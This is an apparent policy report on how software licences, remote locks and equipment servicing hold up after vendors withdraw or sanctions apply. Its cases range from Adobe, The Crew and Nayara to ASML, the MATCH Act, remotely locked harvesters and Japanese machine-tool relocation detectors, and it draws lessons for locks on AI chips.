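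Adobe gave some customers software that no longer needed its servers. Creative Suite 2, a 2005 package that included Photoshop, required online activation. After Adobe retired the activation server, owners could download a special version that worked without it. In a 2016 answer on Adobe's user forum, Smith told an owner to use that version and its serial number instead of the original disc (*Acrobat 7 Pro reinstall on replacement laptop*).

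The download also attracted people who had never bought the software. News spread that Adobe was giving Photoshop away, and the company had to deny it, according to ProDesignTools' *Adobe Says Rumored Free CS2 Software Download Isn't a Giveaway*. An unlocked version works on any computer, whether or not its owner paid. If a departing chip vendor published firmware without a licence lock, smuggled chips of the same model could run it too, because they would also accept the vendor's signature. To help only lawful holders, the vendor would have to issue a permanent licence for each chip, which requires a list of who lawfully holds which one.

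Adobe's solution was also temporary. It retired the Creative Suite 3 activation servers in August 2017 and again supplied a version without activation. Smith (2020) reports in *Photoshop CS2 locked dead program* that by September 2020 Adobe no longer offered these versions of either suite. So owners of Creative Suite 3 had about three years to download a replacement. In its *Creative Suite archive*, Adobe now tells owners of versions 2, 3 and 4 that they can't reinstall the software even from the original disks.

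Notices like this don't always match what works. In *What provisions are you making for Creative Master CS4 owners*, Waller (2021) reported installing and activating version 4 only weeks earlier, despite Adobe's statement. Conversely, a user in *CS3 Re-activate* (2023) complained that a copy installed more than ten years earlier had suddenly required activation. These are isolated forum posts, but they suggest that a holder should test a locked product without its server before relying on it. With an AI chip, the time to test is while the vendor can still fix any problems.

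### *The Crew* and the campaign it started

Ubisoft's racing game *The Crew* depended more on its servers than any of these products. *Stop Killing Games erreicht Brüssel* (Ben, 2026) notes that when Ubisoft closed the servers in 2024, the single-player part stopped working too. Existing installations stopped working immediately.

The closure helped start Stop Killing Games, a campaign to make publishers leave games playable after support ends. Its European petition also sought to stop publishers from remotely disabling games they had sold, according to *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026). The petition collected more than 1.29 million valid signatures and met the signature threshold in 24 EU countries (European Commission, 2026).

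On 16 June 2026, the Commission refused to propose such a law. It said a duty to maintain access to discontinued games "would not be proportionate", and instead planned to begin talks by the end of the year on an industry code of conduct (The Express Tribune, *Stop Killing Games campaign falls short as EU rejects proposal*). The Commission also cited existing copyright and intellectual property law (Washenko, 2026, *The EU won't pursue a mandatory game preservation law*). The campaign then sought an amendment to the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law (Techdirt, 2026, *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU*).

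If the EU won't require publishers to leave games playable, it may not require vendors to leave AI chips usable either. A university that wanted this protection would have to negotiate it before the purchase, while the vendor still wants the sale.

### When sanctions cut off paying customers

In October 2019, Adobe announced that it would deactivate nearly all accounts in Venezuela at the end of the month to comply with a US executive order. Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019) reported that the order blocked the property of Venezuela's government and didn't cover business with individual citizens, and raised the possibility that Adobe was being extra careful. Adobe first said the order also prevented refunds. It agreed to give refunds after customers objected that it had misread the order, according to The Register (2019).

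The US government then gave Adobe a licence to continue serving Venezuela. Adobe promised to restore any lost access within a week and gave subscribers 90 free days. Sanctions law can therefore allow a vendor to resume service, but the vendor has to apply for or receive permission, so a designer or small studio in Caracas could do little except complain.

A larger customer can go to court. On 18 July 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian state company Rosneft. Microsoft soon cut off Nayara's services, including Outlook email and Teams. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court and said it had lost access to its own data and tools despite having "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company,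 for temporary communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

Rediff (2025) dated the cut-off to Monday 28 July, the day the Delhi High Court issued notice of Nayara's petition. Microsoft restored full access at 10 am that Wednesday, before the next hearing, so the court never had to decide whether European sanctions justified the suspension. Nayara cut production at its refinery that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributed this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

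Nayara's dispute with SAP, a German maker of business software, took much longer. SAP's Indian subsidiary suspended Nayara's support on 24 July 2025. Nayara lost access to patches, experts, and the keys needed to install the software on new hardware or change its code, according to *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr* (Bansal, 2025), a Delhi High Court order that refused urgent relief. The software was still on Nayara's computers. The greatest danger was a hardware failure or a newly discovered security flaw, as with an AI chip that no longer gets updates.

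SAP India argued that it couldn't provide support without its German parent and that its officials could be jailed in Germany for trying. Nayara wanted help with a change to India's sales tax, but SAP's lawyer said the company hadn't released a patch for it to anyone. Both arguments appear in Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*.

On 21 September 2026, Justice Vikas Mahajan, a different judge of the same court, sided with Nayara in an interim ruling. The ruling found that the suspension appeared to breach a contract that gave Indian law priority, and ordered SAP India to restore all support at once. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reported that the court thought the Indian subsidiary could do this without its parent. In November, Amar Ujala's *रूसी कंपनी से संबंध पर प्रतिबंध* (2026) reported an order for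 the support to continue.

The outcome of a similar dispute over an AI chip would depend on where the vendor kept its signing key. An Indian court could order a local subsidiary to supply new firmware, but if the key was in California, the subsidiary could not comply. The parent company would have to choose between violating its own government's sanctions and leaving its subsidiary in contempt of court. A vendor that kept a key in each country would avoid this problem, but local courts or governments could then force it to sign firmware that removed a control.

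The departures from Russia affected far more customers. Microsoft, SAP and Oracle all stopped new sales there in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. A program with a permanent licence doesn't need a new sale to keep running, so many customers could carry on for a while, as Nvidia's customers did when it stopped renewing licences for sharing its cards. Customers who later turned to unlicensed copies had little reason to report it, so their number is hard to measure. An increase in unlicensed copies wouldn't necessarily show that people were breaking strong locks, because some could have reused old licences or bought new ones through other countries.

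### Where the law deters people from breaking locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also prohibits supplying tools to do so. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the prohibition on bypassing.

Since 2015, one exemption has allowed a game's lawful owner to bypass its authentication check to restore local play if the publisher stops running the authentication server. The exemption doesn't cover games that need content stored on the publisher's server, and it doesn't allow anyone to sell a tool that bypasses the check for other owners. Few owners could bypass the check themselves, which limits how many people the exemption helps.

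A university with abandoned AI chips would probably need its own exemption. The exemption might not be enough, because a law that required governance locks could set separate penalties for tampering. Legislators could avoid this by stating in the same law what a lawful holder may do once the vendor has gone.

The deterrent also depends on where someone breaks the lock, and even friendly countries can differ. In 1999, the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen helped release DeCSS, a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), an American court barred the hacker magazine *2600* from distributing the program. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003, by which time DeCSS had long been available around the world.

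A hostile government can go further and change the law. On 6 March 2022, Russia's Decree No. 299 cut compensation to zero for patent owners from "unfriendly" countries when the government authorises use of their inventions without consent. Two days later, Federal Law No. 46-FZ let the government list foreign goods that businesses could import without the rights holder's permission. Neither measure gave Russians general permission to copy foreign software or remove its locks. But a government that had weakened foreign owners' rights within two weeks of invading Ukraine would be unlikely to prosecute a state laboratory for unlocking AI chips.

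### One break for everyone, or one for each chip

DeCSS, the program that defeated the DVD lock, shows why media locks are weak protection. Once one person had defeated the lock, everyone else could use the same program, and an unlocked copy of a film played for anyone who received it. A lock tied to an individual chip can be much harder to defeat at scale. If each chip has its own device key and accepts only licences issued for it, stealing one key or licence doesn't unlock other chips.

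An attack on a chip lock would not be limited in this way if the holder had to defeat only something that all the chips share, rather than something unique to each one. Chips of the same model run the same firmware, so a flaw in it could affect all of them. A stolen signing key could be just as damaging. Nvidia's mining limiter ran on separate cards, but one driver released by mistake lifted it for many owners.

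The effect on cost is simple to calculate:

cost per chip = development cost ÷ number of chips + cost of the work on each chip

Suppose, with invented figures, that a method costs $20 million to develop. It could then either be copied to any number of chips for almost nothing or require $2,000 of work on each chip.

| Chips held | Cost per chip if the method can be copied | Cost per chip if each needs separate work |
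|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200,000 | $202,000 |
| 8,000 | $2,500 | $4,500 |
| 100,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The chips that reached Russia through India were worth about $37,500 each. At that price, a smuggler with 100 chips wouldn't pay to develop either method, but a state with 8,000 could afford both. The separate work on each chip would deter the state only if it cost nearly as much as the chip or destroyed a large share of the chips. Even then, a state that couldn't buy replacements at any price might go ahead.

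A method of breaking the lock spreads less easily if it requires separate work on each chip. If someone published a method that could be copied, the smuggler with 100 chips could use it for almost nothing. If each chip needed separate work, the smuggler would still have to pay $2,000 a chip and find people with the right skills and equipment. A lock that requires this work could therefore remain useful against small smugglers after a state had defeated it.

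A state could probably do more than the history of DRM suggests. Hobbyists often publish their successes, so vendors learn of them and can respond, whereas a government laboratory that had unlocked captured chips would have good reason to keep it secret. States can also pay for specialist equipment that few individuals would buy to get around the copy protection on a DVD.

The comparison exaggerates the holder's advantage in one respect. Once a film is unlocked, people can copy it for as long as they like without anything more from the studio. An AI chip can still overheat or wear out after it is unlocked, and its holder can't copy it to make another.

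## What happens to chip factories when equipment makers stop servicing them?

The machines in a chip factory wear out, unlike an unlocked film or program, and their makers provide much of the maintenance. When American equipment makers withdrew from Chinese factories in 2018 and 2022, a factory that was still starting up failed to reach mass production, but factories already in production kept running. These episodes don't fully show what a servicing ban would do, because Dutch engineers could continue much of their work after 2022. The MATCH Act, a bill now before the US Congress, could stop that work too.

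### Why chipmaking tools need constant servicing

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on silicon discs called wafers. For each layer, a deposition tool adds a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it with light, and an etching tool removes the unwanted material. Each wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times.

The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it has never shipped one to China. Chinese fabs rely on its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, especially immersion models, which print finer detail by putting water between the lens and the wafer.

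Each pattern has to line up with the one below it to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), so slight drift in the lithography machine spoils chips. 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, explains that the machines need regular recalibration, that parts of the light source, lens and wafer stage must be replaced on a fixed schedule, and that the software has to change along with the manufacturing process. In etching tools, the plasma that etches a wafer also eats into the chamber around it. In deposition tools, film builds up on the chamber walls until it flakes off onto the wafers.

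Small faults matter because they accumulate over the layers:

yield = (share of chips that survive each layer) ^ (number of layers)

Yield is the share of finished chips that work. Suppose a chip has 40 layers and each layer spoils 0.5% of the chips. The yield is then 82%. If poor maintenance raises the loss to 1% per layer, the yield falls to 67%, and at 2% it falls to 45%. The factory is still running in all three cases, but at a 2% loss per layer it makes little more than half as many working chips from the same wafers as it does at 0.5%.

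Some parts of servicing are much harder to replace than others.

| Part of servicing | Who could take over | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Resident engineers | The same people, working for the fab or a local firm | Lowest |
| Worn chamber parts in etching and deposition tools | Local parts makers, once they can match the quality | Moderate |
| Deep calibration and fault-finding | Experienced local engineers, without the maker's experts to call | High |
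| Software updates | Nobody with the maker's source code, though old versions still run | High |
| Lithography light sources, lenses and wafer stages | A handful of specialised companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States | Highest |

The engineers are the easiest to replace because many would stay in China. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, hire their field engineers in China directly. If their employers withdrew, these engineers could work for someone else, but they would lose access to the toolmaker's parts and its specialists abroad. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese fabs can do daily maintenance themselves but depend heavily on the manufacturer to calibrate core modules, trace difficult faults and repair components.

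American lawmakers also see parts as a weak point. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a draft of the MATCH Act, would direct officials to consider controls on DUV light sources, optics, lasers, some power generators, and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place.

### Fujian Jinhua lost its suppliers before it could start

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed company set up to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. It had built a factory costing more than $5 billion and was preparing for mass production, using technology developed with United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) of Taiwan. The American memory maker Micron accused the two companies of stealing its designs.

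On 29 October 2018, the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding Jinhua to the Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to send it American goods or technology. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days, and UMC suspended its work on the project. Press reports in early 2019 said Jinhua would stop production that March for lack of equipment and materials. It did not become the major DRAM producer its backers had planned.

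Jinhua was unusually vulnerable because a new fab has to install its tools, adjust them to one another and then find out why most of its early chips don't work. Suppliers' engineers do much of this work, and Jinhua lost both them and the partner that knew the manufacturing process. It had no established output to rely on and had had little chance to train its own staff. But we can't tell from its failure how quickly a working factory would decline without service, because Jinhua also lost access to new machines and materials at the same time as it lost its technology partner.

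An American judge acquitted Jinhua of the theft charges in February 2024, more than five years after its suppliers had left. An acquittal can't restore five years of missed production, so the owner of a new factory has much more to lose from a mistaken cut-off than a bank does from a lapse in software support.

### Chinese fabs kept running after October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US government restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China and barred American citizens, residents and companies from helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips unless they had a licence to help. The ban on helping took effect five days later. The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research paused support for machines they had already installed at Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash storage chips, and withdrew staff from its site. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers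 in China.

YMTC was already in mass production. The restrictions hurt its expansion, and in early 2023 the press reported that it was laying off about a tenth of its staff. But YMTC stayed in the market for advanced flash memory and brought out a new generation of chips, although the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce had predicted in December 2022, soon after Washington added YMTC to the Entity List, that it might leave that market by 2024. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that YMTC and the DRAM maker CXMT have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of growth.

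Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, also kept producing chips. In August 2023, less than eleven months after the new rules, Huawei launched a phone with a processor that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process, far beyond the level that Washington had been trying to stop it from reaching. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC's yield on its most advanced processes was less than a third of that of TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, and that SMIC charged 40–50% more.

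Missing service does not account for all of that gap, because SMIC would have had low yields even with American engineers on site. Without EUV machines, Chinese fabs have to expose a wafer several times to print the finest patterns. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) notes that this costs more and lowers yields, but still lets Huawei produce its Ascend AI chips.

| Factory | Stage at the cut-off | What it lost | What happened |
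|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | Preparing for mass production | American tools and engineers, and its technology partner | Didn't reach mass production as planned |
| YMTC, 2022 | In mass production | American support and most new American tools | Kept producing, but expanded more slowly at first |
| SMIC's advanced lines, 2022 | In production | American support and tools for advanced chips | Made 7-nanometre chips at high cost and low yield |

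These fabs kept some outside help. ASML's European and Chinese employees weren't covered by the American restriction on people, and Dutch law has never banned servicing outright. The Netherlands has required export licences for some advanced DUV machines since September 2023 and for two older immersion models since 7 September 2024, but 虎嗅网 notes that it has no general ban on maintaining machines in Chinese fabs. The events of 2022 therefore show that large fabs can continue without resident American engineers, but they provide very little evidence of how long an immersion machine would last without ASML.

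### ASML's reported ability to disable machines

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML could shut down its EUV machines remotely. ASML had reportedly reassured Dutch officials of this when they discussed a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC uses many of the machines. ASML declined to comment.

The report was about EUV machines, so it isn't proof that ASML could disable the DUV machines in Chinese fabs. ASML hasn't publicly explained how a shut-off would work, and there is no public record of the company using one against a customer.

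A remote shut-off would stop a machine at once, provided that the command arrived and the machine executed it. That could deny a captured factory to an invading army on the first day, but a false alarm or a stolen credential could also stop a lawful customer's machine. If ASML only withdrew service, the machine would run normally that day and probably for the next month. Withdrawing service requires no command, so the holder couldn't prevent it by disconnecting the machine, but the effect would depend on wear and on the holder's stock of spare parts.

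For TSMC the two might lead to the same result fairly soon, because EUV machines need even more upkeep than DUV ones. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its factories depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis. An invader would probably get far less help than YMTC had in 2022, when most of its suppliers outside the United States could still visit its site.

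### Why estimates of ASML's machines in China differ

Two figures circulate for how many ASML machines a servicing ban would affect, about 1,400 and about 343, but they measure different things. The larger comes from ASML's own total for China around the end of 2023, which included older lithography machines and measuring equipment as well as immersion machines.

The smaller one covers only immersion DUV machines up to early 2026. 虎嗅网 takes it from an industry report and breaks it down as follows.

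| Immersion model | Estimated machines in China |
|---|---|
| NXT:1970i and earlier | About 45 |
| NXT:1980i | About 270 |
| NXT:2050i | 22 |
| NXT:2100i | 6 |
| Total | About 343 |

This estimate adds up imports over the years, so it includes any machines that have since broken down or that fabs are storing. IO+'s statement that more than 300 of them are thought to be running is therefore uncertain.

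Immersion machines are about a quarter of ASML's installed total, but they are the ones that matter for advanced chips. Nearly four in five are the same model, the NXT:1980i. This would help Chinese fabs after a cut-off, because the same parts and skills would serve about 270 machines, and a broken one could supply parts to others. The market would also be large enough that a local company might consider producing replacements. The six NXT:2100i machines would be much harder to keep running.

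### What the MATCH Act would restrict

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would push American allies to adopt U.S. controls on chipmaking tools. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. The original Senate text and the House draft share a definition of servicing that covers work "whether in-person or remote". It includes installing, calibrating, testing and repairing machines, updating their software or firmware, training staff, adjusting the manufacturing process, and even advising on good maintenance.

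A video call in which an engineer in the Netherlands helps a Chinese colleague trace a fault would therefore need permission, just as a visit would. The definition doesn't cover spare parts, but the bill restricts them separately as components.

The bill's rules for named Chinese chipmakers (including SMIC, YMTC, CXMT and Huawei in the Senate text) can also apply to any foreign machine with any American content, or with chips presumed to have been made using American technology. That would include practically every modern tool. ASML is especially exposed because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego. At the named companies' fabs, the servicing rules could affect etching and deposition tools and many of the older machines among the 1,400, as well as the immersion machines. Both texts exempt existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and operate.

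Allies would get time to adopt matching controls. If they didn't, the United States would apply its rules directly to their companies. The House draft, prepared for a committee vote, was less strict than the Senate bill.

| | Senate bill as introduced | House draft for the April vote |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
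| Servicing at restricted fabs | Needs a licence, which officials are to refuse | Needs a licence, with no express instruction to refuse |
| Expiry | None stated | After five years |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026). Congressional leaders now plan to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The other two are the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, and the latter would block sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. Under the version agreed by early December, as Faisal describes it, allies would have 150 days, and ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China rather than being banned outright. Congress hopes to pass the package before its year-end recess, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*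 (2026). Until Congress publishes the final text, it is unclear how readily officials would grant permission.

If the Commerce Department refused every application, the new wording would have the same effect as a ban. If it approved some for a year at a time, servicing would work rather like a licence lock, because Washington could renew or withhold permission each year. The factory would then have a reason to comply with conditions, but also to prepare for a refusal.

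The MATCH Act's 150-day deadline would give a fab months of warning that service might end, which it could use to buy parts and train staff. Jinhua's and YMTC's suppliers left within days. Both texts of the bill require officials who extend the deadline to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but the debate over the bill has already given Chinese fabs about eight months' notice.

### The Dutch government's objections

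The Dutch government objects mainly to another country deciding what ASML may do. On 25 November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). People's Daily Online is Chinese state media and has an interest in the dispute, but other outlets carried similar Dutch statements. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

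Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). The White House may not accept responsibility for the bill. According to 葉, a senior European official said that the White House had described it as Congress's initiative.

虎嗅网, citing Reuters, describes two Dutch plans. The first is to work with the European Commission, Germany and France to keep the MATCH Act out of the defence bill. Germany has a stake because Zeiss, a German company, makes the optics for ASML's machines. The second, if the MATCH Act passes, is to ask Washington not to enforce it and to look for ways to respond. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, didn't say what these might be. The first plan appears to be failing, since the chair of the Senate Banking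 Committee now backs the MATCH Act.

China could also penalize companies for complying with foreign sanctions. IO+ reports that the country adopted decrees this year threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to do so. ASML could then face a conflict like SAP's in India, but with far more money at stake and a less independent court.

### Would output decay, or would others take over?

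Supporters of the bill expect a service ban to be effective even though a sales ban no longer would be. If Chinese memory makers already have enough machines for three years of expansion, refusing to sell them more will achieve little for that long, but their existing machines still need maintenance. IO+ estimates that yields would start to degrade 12 to 18 months after ASML stopped servicing the machines. It gives no source, and no public case confirms the estimate. IO+ also reports that FDD Action, a Washington campaign group that backs the bill, sees DUV machines as the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control.

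ASML's leaders disagree. Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive, argued at a forum that the machines would not stop if ASML's engineers left, because other technicians would soon take over the repairs. According to 虎嗅网, he also warned that once Chinese fabs had learned to maintain the machines themselves, a later change of policy would not reverse that. Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, told reporters in October that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). IO+ reports that other critics think Chinese companies would take the machines apart and copy them.

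ASML has a large financial interest in this argument. Servicing and upgrading installed machines brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 28% of its revenue worldwide. A ban on both sales and servicing of immersion machines in China could cut its total revenue by 14–15%, an estimate that 虎嗅网 attributes to Bank of America and IO+ attributes to Dassen. JPMorgan's estimate, reported by 葉, is a 10% reduction in 2028. Fouquet may still be right, and few people know more about what ASML's machines need, but he would have good reason to make the same argument even if he expected Chinese fabs to struggle.

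Past cases support part of what he says. YMTC kept producing after it lost Lam's and KLA's resident engineers, so somebody took over enough of the maintenance. That is decent evidence for etching, deposition and inspection tools, but weak evidence for lithography, where the parts are hardest to make and ASML remained available. Jinhua is the supporters' best case, but none of the established fabs they most want to restrict is in Jinhua's position. A servicing ban would probably do the most harm to new production lines still being installed when it began.

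The claim that cut-offs speed up Chinese alternatives is harder to test. Naura, one of China's largest toolmakers, roughly doubled its revenue between 2022 and 2024, which fits ASML's argument. But the Chinese government had been subsidising the industry for years before October 2022, and Naura's customers were building fabs quickly, which could also explain the growth. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers, though it had not yet produced working chips. That work took place while ASML was still servicing DUV machines in China.

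John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, draws the opposite conclusion from the same ambition. He told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would inevitably use the machines to build its own industry and push ASML out, IO+ reports. That would mean continued servicing only delays the loss of ASML's market while helping its future competitors. Fouquet's argument implies instead that servicing keeps Chinese fabs from investing seriously in independence. The evidence since 2018 fits Moolenaar's view of China's intentions somewhat better, since the investment went ahead regardless. But it doesn't rule out that a ban would speed up the investment, and a fab with no other way to repair its machines would surely spend more on finding one.

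The two predictions also cover different periods. Output could fall for two or three years while local companies learned to make the missing parts, and then recover with ASML permanently excluded. Whether this is worthwhile for the United States depends on how much it values a delay of that length. A government might value it highly, given how quickly AI has advanced in 2026.

The decline would also be uneven. Repeated exposure, the technique used to make Huawei's Ascend chips, needs very precise alignment, so drift that would ruin an AI chip might hardly affect a simple chip for a washing machine. A fab short of parts could use its best-maintained machines for the most important work and let the rest deteriorate. The supporters' hope that AI chips would suffer first is technically plausible, but a government could offset some of the effect by giving AI chips priority.

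### Why the same approach would work badly on chips

An AI chip needs far less upkeep than the machines that made it, which have lenses to recalibrate and chambers to clean. Chips do fail, and the cooling equipment and power supplies around them need attention, but ordinary data-centre staff can do most of this work without the vendor. If the supporters are right, losing service threatens a lithography machine's output within a couple of years at most. A chip might go that long without vendor service and show no visible effect.

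A toolmaker keeps influence over a machine after the sale because the customer will need parts. A chip vendor has to build in that dependence deliberately, which is one reason why proposals for AI chips rely on licences and other locks. The chip's holder can then try to remove the lock, whereas a fab can't get round a worn-out light source by changing software and has to obtain another.

Immersion machines are also fewer and easier to track than AI chips. China has a few hundred of them in a small number of known buildings, and ASML's staff have worked on most of them. Nvidia's location service alone covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and smugglers have hidden others from the company. Stopping service to a fab can still limit its future production of AI chips, but it doesn't affect the chips already made.

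## What happened to other remotely lockable machines after sanctions or seizure?

Several manufacturers can lock machines they have already sold. Whether such a lock still works after the vendor relationship breaks down depends largely on whether it needs a connection. In 2022, a remote lock reportedly stopped combine harvesters that Russian troops had stolen in Ukraine, because the harvesters could still receive commands. Many Japanese machine tools lock themselves offline when moved, but this does not stop machines that were already in Russian arms factories when the war began. In the United States, an online lock apparently disabled solar inverters whose owners were not involved in the dispute that led to it. By comparison, Russia's mobile networks lost two major vendors and kept running, with no reported lock.

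| Case | Trigger | Did the lock need a connection? | Share affected | How long the effect lasted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machines stolen in Ukraine, 2022 | Theft by Russian troops | Yes | An unknown part of 27 machines | At least until the report of 1 May 2022 | One unnamed contact |
| Machine tools with relocation detectors | Movement or strong vibration | No | Unknown, with no documented case in Russia or China | Until the maker resets the machine | Documents from makers, their trade association and Japan's government |
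| Nokia and Ericsson equipment in Russia, from 2022 | The vendors left | No lock reported | Operators that used either vendor | Open-ended | Company statements and forecasts |
| Deye solar inverters, 2024 | A dispute over sales rights | Yes, by most accounts | "A few", according to the maker | Unknown | Conflicting company statements and forum posts |

### The harvesters from Melitopol

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, a city in southern Ukraine, in early March 2022. Over the following weeks, troops emptied Agrotek, a John Deere dealership there, according to Fylyppov and Lister's CNN report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. They began with two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, and eventually took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million.

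Some of the machines went to a nearby village. Others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia, where GPS last located them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. The thieves then found they couldn't start the harvesters, because somebody had locked them remotely.

The lock worked because the dealer still had a connection to the harvesters after they were stolen. They kept transmitting their position and could still accept a command, even though the thieves had physical possession of them for the whole journey. If the connection had failed first, nobody could have locked them remotely.

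The evidence that the machines were remotely locked is thin. CNN relied on one contact in Melitopol, whom it didn't name for safety reasons. Farm Equipment (2022), an American trade magazine, credited the dealer with disabling the machines, and the German broadcaster DW also carried the story, but both relied on CNN. A camera recorded a truck with a white "Z", a Russian military marking, carrying some of the equipment, which supports the account of the theft but not the claim that the machines were locked.

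It is also unclear how many machines the lock stopped, since the contact spoke only of harvesters in Chechnya. At the time of the report, the equipment was at a farm near Grozny, and the thieves had apparently found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock. It isn't known whether they succeeded. The contact said the thieves could make some money either way by selling the harvesters for parts. A thief with locked AI chips could similarly sell the memory, power supplies and network cards from the same servers, since those would still work.

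### Machine tools that lock when they move

The closest existing equivalent to a location lock on an AI chip is the relocation detector that some makers fit to computer-controlled machine tools. It stops the machine if somebody moves it and keeps it stopped until the maker authorises a restart. These tools cut metal into precise shapes and can make parts for cars or missiles, so many governments restrict their export.

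The Japanese company Yamazaki Mazak began fitting relocation detectors to all its new machines around 2008, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*. After each move, the owner needs a different code from Mazak. In *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*, the magazine's editor, Vernyi, praised the company for doing more than the law required. Mazak's American president accepted that the company might lose some business.

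*Export Control* describes a stricter procedure at DMG MORI, another large maker. An authorised employee first registers the GPS coordinates of the approved site and the name of the colleague who will visit it. The colleague takes a second GPS reading on site, and the two locations must match before the machine can run. DMG MORI says it equips all its machines this way, but this may not include older machines, since DMG MORI (2024) was still "expanding the installation" of such devices that August.

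Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has encouraged detectors mainly by making exports easier for companies that fit them. Buyers of controlled machine tools normally promise to get the exporter's consent before moving them. METI (2009) waived this requirement for machines with detectors if they stayed in the same country and kept the same owner and user. METI (2010) replaced the 2009 notice with a formal rule. METI (2025) made machines with detectors eligible for a type of bulk export licence to certain countries from 28 May 2025.

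METI went further for "stock sales", in which a company ships machines abroad before it has found a final buyer. Since March 2014, it has required the detector for stock sales to a group of destinations that includes China and India. The Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC, 2015), a Japanese export-control body, asked METI to drop the requirement for seven of them, including Singapore, Taiwan and Vietnam. CISTEC thought the rule reasonable for China and India, where detectors had made stock sales possible for the first time. But stock sales to the seven had previously been possible without detectors, and CISTEC complained that Japanese makers already carried a heavier burden after export than their Western competitors.

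Petrie suggests much the same arrangement for AI chips, in which holders could accept a lock in return for easier approval of future purchases. Japan's experience suggests that this can make locks widespread without a general mandate, but that exporters will object when a concession becomes a condition for sales they could already make.

### What the lock does to lawful owners

*For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a notice from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, shows a warning label for machines that stop when somebody moves them or when vibration exceeds a set limit. The machines stop whether they are being smuggled or the owner is just rearranging a workshop. Owners are supposed to contact the supplier before any move, or the manufacturer if they can't reach the supplier. This applies even if the owner is going bankrupt, is moving the machine to escape a disaster,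 or has received a government order to move it.

The notice doesn't name anyone to contact if the manufacturer has closed. DMG MORI's procedure also requires an employee to visit the new site, which would be difficult in a war zone and might be illegal in a sanctioned country. A factory owner who moves a machine away from the fighting could therefore be unable to use it.

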